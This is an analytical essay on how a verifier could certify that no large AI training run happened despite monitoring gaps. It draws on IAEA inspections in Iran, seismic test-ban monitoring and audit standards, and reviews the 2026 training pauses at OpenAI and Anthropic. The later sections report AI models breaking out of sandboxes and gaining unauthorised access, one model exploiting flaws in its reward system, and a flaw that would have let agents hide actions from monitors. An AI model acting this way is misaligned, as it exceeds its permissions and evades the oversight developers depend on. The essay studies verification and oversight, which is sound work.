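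The narrower conclusion is not an accusation, and it can last for years. In a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation.

Even the IAEA's broader conclusion relies on finding "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025), which doesn't mean that there are none. This finding is strong evidence only if the IAEA would probably have found indications of a secret program if there were one. The conclusion doesn't give that probability, so a reader can't tell from it whether the chance was 50% or 95%.

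### Iran and "continuity of knowledge"

Inspectors don't have time to measure every container of uranium on every visit, so after measuring one, they can seal it and point a camera at where it is stored. If the seal is intact on the next visit and the footage shows that nobody moved the container, they can rely on the old measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, the old measurement is still evidence of what the container held then, but inspectors have to measure again to know what it holds now.

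In Iran, the IAEA first lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran had allowed cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings. The cameras kept running, but Iran would hand over the footage only if negotiators revived the agreement.

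In June 2021, an attack on a workshop in Iran destroyed a camera, and when Iran showed inspectors the remains, the part that stored the recording was missing. That year, according to a report quoted by Crisis Group, the IAEA's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined". In June 2022, during a dispute with the IAEA's board, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras. The workshops then went unrecorded for nearly a year. In May 2023, the IAEA reinstalled cameras at workshops in Isfahan, but Iran did not give it access to the recordings.

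The IAEA later concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. If inspectors returned, they could count the machines Iran showed them, but they wouldn't know whether there were others. According to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), since February 2021 inspectors had not had the access they needed to verify activity in the workshops. The IAEA therefore couldn't estimate how many centrifuges Iran had or establish whether Iran was still making them.

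The IAEA's record of Iran's uranium was much better until it stopped on 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on that day, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the other 8 kg was an estimate. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has warned that the 440.9 kg could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At that rate, 8 kg would be less than a fifth of what one bomb needs.

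The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported in February that Iran had later let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant under construction. But inspectors did not get into the bombed sites, which had held the enriched uranium. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the only inspections the IAEA reported that year were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

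IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such highly enriched uranium every month. When the IAEA issued its report of 13 November 2026, inspectors had not checked Iran's stockpile for 17 months. In that report, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Diversion means taking declared material away from peaceful use. Grossi's statement is much weaker than a conclusion that Iran had diverted uranium.

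Even before the war, inspectors could not verify that there had been no diversion, as the IAEA's board found on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. One reason was that Iran had failed to explain man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, according to UN News (2025). The IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to a nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, but could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards.

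Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but no inspector has seen it, so the IAEA has no more readings from it than from an undeclared plant. The IAEA planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. In its November 2026 report, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency acknowledged that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

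Satellite images filled very little of the gap. They showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had stored enriched uranium. But the Associated Press reported that the IAEA couldn't confirm the purpose of the activity it had seen at enrichment sites without visiting them.

### What Iran's gap does and does not suggest

Iran blames its attackers for the missing data. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The attacks explain why inspections stopped in June 2025 better than they explain why Iran has since refused them at the same sites.

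But Iran might refuse even if it had diverted nothing, since an inspector's report on the uranium's location could help somebody bomb it. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. If the probability of refusal without diversion is 80%, the likelihood ratio of the refusal can't exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. An initial 20% probability of diversion would then rise to about 24% at most.

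A gap in monitoring can be weak evidence that Iran diverted uranium, even if Iran could have diverted enough for ten bombs without being detected. A government would worry too little if it considered only the likelihood ratio, but it might repeat the 2003 mistake over Iraq if it considered only the quantity.

Inspectors could still fill much of the gap in their knowledge if they returned. Finding and measuring all 440.9 kg would show that the declared stockpile was intact. If they found only 400 kg, the rest could be under rubble, dispersed by the bombing or hidden, and inspectors would face the same problem Blix faced in Iraq.

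### The 1963 dispute over inspections

During negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, seismologists could record shaking from underground tests but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

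The War on the Rocks article treats both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A calculation supports that view. Suppose instruments record 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections have a 10% chance of reaching the test, and three have a 4% chance. If better instruments cut the number of ambiguous tremors to 14, the chances rise to 50% and 21%. Three inspections with the better instruments would therefore be about twice as likely to reach the test as seven with the worse ones.

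These figures are invented, and real inspectors would inspect the most suspicious tremors. A state that tested repeatedly would also be more likely to be caught. But neither proposal could guarantee detection, and seismology could not determine what chance of detection was high enough.

### Threshold monitoring: the largest explosion that could hide

Seismologists usually report what their instruments detected. Frode Ringdal and Tormod Kværna of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research center, developed a method that also uses the hours when the instruments detected nothing. The method continuously calculates an upper limit on the size of any seismic event that might have occurred in a chosen area (Ringdal and Kværna, 1992, *Continuous seismic threshold monitoring*).

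The ground is never completely still, so every working station always records some shaking. For each moment when an explosion could have occurred, the method takes the shaking recorded when waves from the test site would have reached the station. It then calculates how large an explosion would produce that much shaking. A much larger explosion would probably have shaken the station more than it recorded.

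One station's estimate can be wrong, because the same explosion produces stronger or weaker signals in different places. Combining stations helps. In simplified form, the probability that an explosion of magnitude m would stay within the recorded shaking everywhere is:

P(hidden) = Φ((a₁ − m) / σ) × Φ((a₂ − m) / σ) × Φ((a₃ − m) / σ)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the magnitudes that match the shaking at three stations, and σ is the typical scatter between stations. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below its mean plus x standard deviations. The 90% limit is the magnitude at which P(hidden) falls to 10%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stations' errors are independent.

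The table uses invented readings and a scatter of 0.2.

| Situation | Station A | Station B | Station C | 90% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All quiet | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Other shaking drowns out A | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A stops recording | – | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three stop recording | – | – | – | No limit |

Magnitude is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.3 means about twice as much shaking. When station A fails, its term drops out of the formula and the limit rises. A noisy station has nearly the same effect as a broken one. The method never treats a missing reading as a reading of zero. If every station fails, an explosion of any size could have gone unrecorded.

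### One month at Novaya Zemlya

In *Continuous seismic threshold monitoring of the northern Novaya Zemlya test site*, Kværna (1992) applied the method to a Russian nuclear test site in the Arctic for all of February 1992. The data came from three arrays (groups of seismometers) in Norway and Finland, 1,100 to 2,280 km from the site.

The 90% limit rose above magnitude 2.6 for about 50 minutes of the month's 696 hours, or 0.12% of the time. Kværna traced each peak to a distant earthquake, a closer event such as a mining explosion, or a short gap in data from ARCESS, the best array. The highest peak was magnitude 3.25, so an explosion much larger than that would probably have shown up even at the worst moment.

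Using several arrays greatly reduced the number of times the limit exceeded a given magnitude, because an earthquake rarely produces the same shaking at every array as an explosion at the test site would. The limit exceeded magnitude 2.6 on 293 occasions with ARCESS alone, but on only 56 with the three arrays together. Above magnitude 3.0, the number fell from 41 to 3.

Kværna concluded that, in practice, these results meant no event of magnitude 2.6 or more had occurred at the site that month. An explosion that large would have had to coincide with one of the short peaks, all of which had other explanations. If the explosion's timing were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 800.

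But a state trying to evade detection wouldn't choose the time at random. Kværna considered deliberate timing but thought it unrealistic, because the state would have to predict a peak and know exactly how the network was performing. This argument is convincing for earthquakes but less so for mining explosions, which caused many of the peaks. Some of the mines were in Russia, so the state under scrutiny could in principle have scheduled the blasts. It would still have had to keep the test small and time it to within a minute or so.

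The choice of 2.6 also deserves some caution, since Kværna chose it partly because he could explain every peak above it. He could not match several intervals between 2.5 and 2.6 to any known event. During these intervals, the noise at ARCESS was high or its data had gaps. The limit stayed below 2.5 for 99.72% of the month, or all but about two hours.

The method has been tested to some extent on real explosions. Kværna scaled down recordings of a Soviet nuclear test from October 1990 to magnitude 2.6 and added them to ordinary noise, which is similar to doing a known training run to check that a chip monitor works. Later, the Russian Navy set off many small underwater explosions near the wreck of the submarine *Kursk*. *Regional Seismic Threshold Monitoring*, by Kværna, Mykkeltveit and colleagues, used these explosions to study the method's performance at magnitudes of about 1.0 to 2.5.

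The limit applies to ground shaking rather than explosive energy. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so a more powerful device could produce the same magnitude as a smaller, unmuffled one.

The worst-case bound for compute follows the same reasoning, except that a training run can be spread across gaps, pausing when monitoring resumes and continuing in the next gap. An explosion is over almost instantly, so five separate ten-minute gaps give a state five chances to hide a small test but don't let it hide one five times as large. However, training takes far longer than an explosion. For the operator with 100,000 chips, 0.12% of a year's chip-hours could provide only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

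### The War on the Rocks argument about AI

The War on the Rocks article applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Neither state could start a training run above a set size without declaring it first. The agreement would be meant to give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping the capability of their models. A jointly controlled technical body would compare tamper-evident records with lists of chips, and could ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation.

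The article mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. It builds on the argument by arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also expose the other's weaknesses. To check the size of a training run, a verifier might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power or which sites do military work.

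Better analysis doesn't remove this conflict. Software that recognises a forbidden run could also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking totals, and a rival could store the data now and analyse it with better tools later. Any remaining uncertainty would give domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more intrusive checks.

The article lists outage records as sensitive data because they could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. But a verifier needs those records to judge whether a gap is suspicious. If states withhold them for ordinary security reasons, gaps become more common among innocent states, and each gap becomes weaker evidence of cheating. Iran's refusals are hard to interpret for much the same reason.

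The article proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the evidence of compliance is separate from everything else. The inspected state should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Some systems attempt this by giving the verifier only hashes. According to the article, nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state, which seems right, since none of the designs has faced one.

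It also limits the comparison with nuclear weapons to methods of verification. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting advantage, that country might see no reason to accept monitoring.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear work often leaves physical evidence. Inspectors found the particles at Iran's undeclared sites many years after the program had ended. A chip that finishes a training run and clears its memory leaves no comparable trace of what it computed. If nobody recorded its activity at the time, a later visit to the data center is unlikely to reveal it. A gap in chip records is therefore more like the lost record of Iran's centrifuge production than the missed checks on its uranium, which inspectors could partly make up for by measuring the stockpile again.

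The trained model does survive as a file, but counting files is much less useful than weighing uranium. If Iran moved 40 kg of uranium, inspectors would find 40 kg less in the original place, whereas an operator can copy a model to a hidden drive and leave the original unchanged.

Chips are easier to verify than nuclear material in other ways. A few firms make most of them, so a verifier could learn from the factories how many exist. Iran made its own centrifuges, so when the IAEA lost access to the camera footage, inspectors had no foreign manufacturer's sales records to use instead. Inspectors could use such records for a country that buys its AI chips abroad, but a country that makes its own, as China increasingly does, could create the same problem as Iran.

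A large training run is also harder to hide than a bomb's worth of uranium. On the assumptions used earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chips running for a year, plus the power and cooling they need. Unused computing time can't be saved for later, whereas a state that diverts uranium can keep it for decades before using it.

Finding AI chips in operation proves very little, however, because they have so many legitimate uses, such as running models that answer customers' questions. Uranium enriched to 60%, by contrast, is suspicious wherever it is found because it has almost no ordinary civilian use.

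The comparison with test-ban monitoring fails mainly because monitoring AI training requires the consent of the state being monitored. Seismic waves cross borders, so the arrays in Norway and Finland could monitor Novaya Zemlya without Russia's permission. The signals that distinguish training from other work come from inside the data center, or from a power meter beside it, and the state that controls the site can cut them off. Chip monitoring could therefore end as abruptly as uranium monitoring did in Iran, including for reasons unrelated to cheating. Data centers could also be targets in a war, and their owners might not want to tell an enemy which ones were still working.

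## What a certificate of no training can claim

Like the IAEA, a verifier of AI chips would have to word its findings so that governments could rely on them. The most useful document it could issue is a negative certificate, a signed statement that no training of a specified kind took place on specified chips during a specified period. One long gap in the monitoring record can force the verifier to make a weaker claim.

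### Four statements, from strongest to weakest

| Statement | Evidence the verifier needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| "No training took place" | Trustworthy readings that would catch training of any size, from every chip the operator could use anywhere | One chip unmonitored for an hour |
| "No run above X took place on these chips" | A list of the chips, sensors that would probably catch training, and gaps too small for a run of size X | Gaps that together could hold X |
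| "We found no sign of such a run" | A search of the available records, and an estimate of how often it would succeed | A search too weak to find a real run |
| "We cannot conclude" | A list of what is missing | New evidence that settles the matter |

At almost all working data centers, a verifier cannot certify that no training took place, because a single chip can train a very small model in an hour. A verifier could certify this for chips that stayed in sealed crates for the whole period.

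"No run above X took place on these chips" leaves out small runs and other sites, so a verifier has some hope of supporting it. The worst-case formula gives the largest run that the gaps could hold. Anything larger would spill over into monitored hours, where the sensors need to see a certain amount of training before they will probably catch it. So:

smallest detectable run = largest run the gaps could hold + smallest amount the sensors would catch

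If the result is below X, the verifier can make the statement. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule covers only development, the verifier also doesn't have to check every claim about how customers used finished models, as long as it can establish how much compute went into development. They add that since no check is perfect, the conclusion will be a probability, such as 90% that the operator complied. A verifier who leaves out the chance of error overstates the evidence.

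The statement "We found no sign of such a run" reports only the result of a search, so it can be true even if the search was careless. The AI company Anthropic published a fairly careful statement of this kind in August 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors searched records of recent internal tests for cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. They found none among the tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software. Anthropic said which records it had searched but did not give the probability that the monitors would have noticed a breakout.

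That probability can be low. In an assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions).

A verifier that says "we cannot conclude" is not accusing anyone, as the IAEA's wording on Iran illustrates. It should still list what is missing, so that readers can judge whether a visit or a document would resolve the question.

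### A certificate before and after an outage

Larch Hill is a fictional data center with 50,000 chips. It is the only known site of an operator that has promised not to exceed 10^26 FLOP in any run. The verifier uses the buffer suggested by Baker and colleagues and applies half that limit, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at the site.

The verifier assumes that each chip can perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, 2.5 times the figure in the running example, to allow for 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

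During 2027, the sensors miss 3.5 million of the site's 438 million chip-hours, enough for 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. To measure the detection probability, the verifier arranges 30 disguised training runs of 10^23 FLOP each, without warning the people who read the alarms. The sensors catch all 30. If they caught fewer than 90% of such runs on average, they would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 30.

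If the network carrying the readings had failed from 3 to 12 October, all 50,000 chips would have gone unmonitored for 240 hours. The chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in those 12 million chip-hours.

| Item | Without the outage | With the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | No training run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP took place on the listed chips. | We found no sign of a training run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. We cannot exclude one. |
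| Scope | 50,000 chips at Larch Hill, listed by serial number | The same |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | The same |
| Gaps | Scattered sensor faults: 2.0 million chip-hours. Software update in one hall: 1.5 million | The same, plus the network failure of 3–12 October: 12.0 million |
| Smallest detectable run | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detection probability for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 90% | Could be zero, if the run stayed inside the gaps |
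| Assumptions | The list is complete, the readings are authentic, no chip exceeds 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and any disguise resembles those tested | The same |
| Known exceptions | 30 test runs, 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total | The same |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2028 | 31 March 2028, the deadline for a follow-up inspection |

The outage alone is slightly too short for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator would also have needed to use more than half of the year's smaller gaps, many of which were caused by faults in single servers. The verifier may consider this unlikely and say so in a note, but can't rule it out.

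The verifier could keep the stronger wording by raising the number, since the evidence still supports "no run above 6 × 10^25 FLOP". That claim would be accurate, but it wouldn't establish that the operator had stayed below the agreed limit.

An expiry date makes sense even for a statement about the past, because somebody may later discover a way to disguise training that the sensors would have missed, or factory records may reveal chips that were not on the list. The operator will also eventually delete its stored records, and after that nobody can recheck the work.

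METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already uses parts of this format. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside four companies. The report's heading gives the exact four weeks covered. It also states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

### How auditors word missing evidence

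Financial auditors have long had rules for missing evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers cases in which an auditor can't give the usual clean opinion on a company's accounts. When evidence is missing, the auditor asks whether any undetected errors could be material, meaning large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. The auditor also asks whether they could be pervasive, which roughly means they could affect the accounts as a whole rather than a few items.

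If the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of a named problem. An auditor hired too late to watch the annual stock count might qualify the opinion on that point. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, as they might be after a fire destroyed most of the company's ledgers, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that they express no opinion.

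For Larch Hill, a qualified opinion would be more informative than either sentence in the right-hand column of the certificate. The verifier could write: "Except for 3–12 October, when we had no readings, no training run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP took place on the listed chips." The evidence supports this statement because the smaller gaps can't hold such a run. But a politician quoting the certificate could easily drop the exception.

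A disclaimer would be right if the verifier found that the list of chips was unreliable, because an incomplete list casts doubt on every total in the certificate. An outage affects only certain chips on certain dates.

Accountants also make a statement like "we found no sign". After a review, which involves less work than an audit, they report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Readers are supposed to know that this offers less assurance than an audit opinion.

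Under the standard, an auditor who can't carry out one check may still give a clean opinion if another source supplies enough evidence. Larch Hill's electricity supplier might be one. If a busy chip uses 1 kWh an hour and an idle one 0.2 kWh, as in the earlier example, the site would use 12 GWh in ten days with every chip busy and 2.4 GWh with every chip idle. A reading of 7.2 GWh would mean 6 million busy chip-hours, enough for about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the smaller gaps brings the total to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier could restore the original statement. The operator might have got more arithmetic from each kWh by running its chips slowly, but it would have needed a gain of over 70% to reach the limit.

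The choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer depends on what the missing evidence could conceal, regardless of whether it was destroyed in a fire or withheld. If managers are blocking access, though, the auditor must ask them to stop, inform the people who oversee them and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal. The auditor must also consider what the obstruction implies about the risk of fraud.

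This division suits compute monitoring well. The amount of training that a gap could hold should determine the wording of the certificate, while the likelihood ratio of the gap should determine how suspicious the verifier becomes. The precedent is less helpful on consequences. A company with a disclaimer on its accounts may have trouble borrowing money, which gives it a reason to keep good records. An agreement on AI would have to create that incentive itself.

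### Who should pay for an unexplained gap

People who would count unexplained gaps against the operator argue that it would otherwise benefit from hiding data. At Larch Hill, an operator who trains in monitored hours faces at least a 90% chance of detection, but might face none during an outage. If outages carry no penalty, a dishonest operator will arrange one, and an honest operator gains nothing by buying spare sensors. The operator is also best able to prevent a gap and explain it afterwards. Similarly, some courts allow jurors to infer that evidence destroyed by one side would have hurt that side's case.

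Opponents of such a presumption fear false accusations. In the earlier example of 1,000 operators, 16 of the 56 with gaps were innocent. If 50 operators had trained instead of 200, 29 would have gaps, and 19 of those would be innocent. An agreement that works well makes violations rare, so most of the operators presumed guilty would be innocent.

They also worry that a government could use a harmless outage as a pretext for leaving an agreement. A hostile third party might cause the outage, and then the presumption would punish the victim. The monitored state doesn't always create the gap, as the attacks that ended inspections in Iran showed.

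The verifier can resolve much of this dispute by treating withholding a certificate and alleging a violation as separate decisions. An operator with a large gap in its data loses its certificate whatever the cause, but the verifier accuses it of a violation only if other evidence makes training likely. The threat of losing the certificate deters operators from hiding data when the loss would hurt them more than the hidden training would help. A government that has limited its own training in return for a rival's promise may still treat a missing certificate as a broken promise, however neutrally the verifier words it.

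### Rules between ignoring a gap and alleging a violation

One compromise is an outage allowance, an amount of missing data that the agreement permits. A dishonest operator will plan to use all of it, so the allowance has to be harmless even if fully used. At Larch Hill, 5 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 13.9 million chip-hours, or the whole site for 11.6 days a year. If the operator had ten such sites, the same allowance would have to cover all of them, leaving about 28 hours for each. An allowance set in days per site would therefore be far too generous to large operators.

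The agreement could also require the operator to shut down the chips if monitoring stops for too long. With a limit of 24 hours without readings, the chips at Larch Hill could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP during the October outage, and the original certificate would have remained valid. The electricity meter could confirm the shutdown. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100, the nine idle days would cost about $22 million. That would give the operator a strong incentive to repair the network, but it would also be a heavy penalty if the fault was accidental.

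Gaps that exceed the allowance need an investigation. In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for this purpose. Larch Hill's operator could show the commission the failed network part and the repair records.

If doubts remained, the verifier could conduct a focused investigation, with more frequent random checks and more interviews at the site. Baker and colleagues note that the expense of such an investigation also gives operators a reason to be careful. But extra checks on the chips would be of limited use for a past gap, because they mainly show what the chips are doing now. The verifier would learn more about October from saved copies of models, electricity bills and the people who were working there.

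A more intrusive investigation could reveal trade secrets. Normally a compliance test would report only yes or no, but the verifier could ask for more detail. More people could also examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees and perhaps ending with the verifier reading the code directly.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator turns off some or all of its chips. This would be expensive. It would assure the verifier that no violation was continuing on the declared chips, but it wouldn't reveal what those chips had done in October.

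Finally, the parties enforcing the agreement could impose part of a penalty, or impose all of it with some probability, to deter operators from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. If each of five suspicious outages brought a fifth of the full penalty, an operator who spread a training run over all five would receive the whole penalty. But an honest operator with one suspicious outage would receive a fifth of it for doing nothing wrong, which is a good reason to try the milder steps first.

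### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused some of their training. No agreement required the pauses and no verifier was checking them, so outsiders had little evidence except the companies' own statements.

OpenAI's August announcement followed a July attack in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic's announcement followed the incidents with its Claude models. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

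| Announcement | What the company said had stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

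None of these means "no training took place". OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that smaller-scale training was continuing. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither company was stopping development.

In their August posts, both companies described the paused work by its type and by their own view of its risk. Neither gave a number of chips, an amount of compute, or the dates on which the training pauses began and ended, so the announcements also don't amount to a claim that "no run above X took place on these chips." Even a verifier with perfect readings from every chip would struggle to check whether the described work had paused, because the chips could have switched from a paused run to a permitted one and drawn just as much power.

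The compute involved could be large. At the speed in the running example, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 11 days. Outsiders don't know how many chips the paused work would have used, or what those chips did instead.

Press coverage did little to fill the gap. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) all based their reports of the August pause on OpenAI's own account, so together they provide little more evidence than one article would.

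Outsiders also couldn't tell when a company had paused without saying so. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks, which was probably under way on 19 August. Most of its RL had resumed by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

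According to the same Anthropic post, in February the company discarded three days of RL on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in its reward system. Training then resumed from an earlier copy. The discarded training had used compute, but an inspector who examined only the final model might have found no trace of it.

I still believe that the pauses happened. Hundreds of employees would probably have known if they hadn't, and the announcements were embarrassing as well as flattering. But the public evidence isn't enough to certify the pauses, so a verifier would have to write "we cannot conclude".

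The September pause illustrates the difference. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and had teams of AI agents test its defences. The company said it resumed on 1 October after making repairs (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Earlier in the year, a separate review by two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

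### What embedded evaluators could add

Both companies have since let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company computers and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

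OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access varies with the task but can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

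An evaluator with access like this could check a pause much more directly than one using a power meter. If the company said a run was on hold, the evaluator could look for copies of the model saved during the pause, read the list of jobs sent to the chips, and ask the engineers what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. They also note that temporary access to code would give a verifier correctly labelled examples of training to improve its classifiers.

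This access might change a claim about a pause from "we cannot conclude" to "we found no sign". To go further, evaluators would need a full account of the company's chip-hours, and none of the announced projects is meant to produce one. The access also began after the pauses had ended or, for OpenAI's largest run, after the pause had been announced. Evaluators would therefore have to reconstruct what happened in August and September from the companies' own records.

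Restrictions on access also create gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

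The right to publish matters as much as access, because a clean certificate means little if the operator could have suppressed a bad one. According to Infobae, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish anything, so the absence of bad findings from them is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which would let it list the gaps in a certificate.

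An evaluator already in place could prepare for the next pause. On the first day of the pause, the company could give the evaluator a list of the affected runs and chips, and hashes of each model's latest saved copy. If the hashes still matched when the pause ended, and the job records accounted for the chips during the pause, the evaluator could report how much undeclared training might have happened in the remaining gaps.
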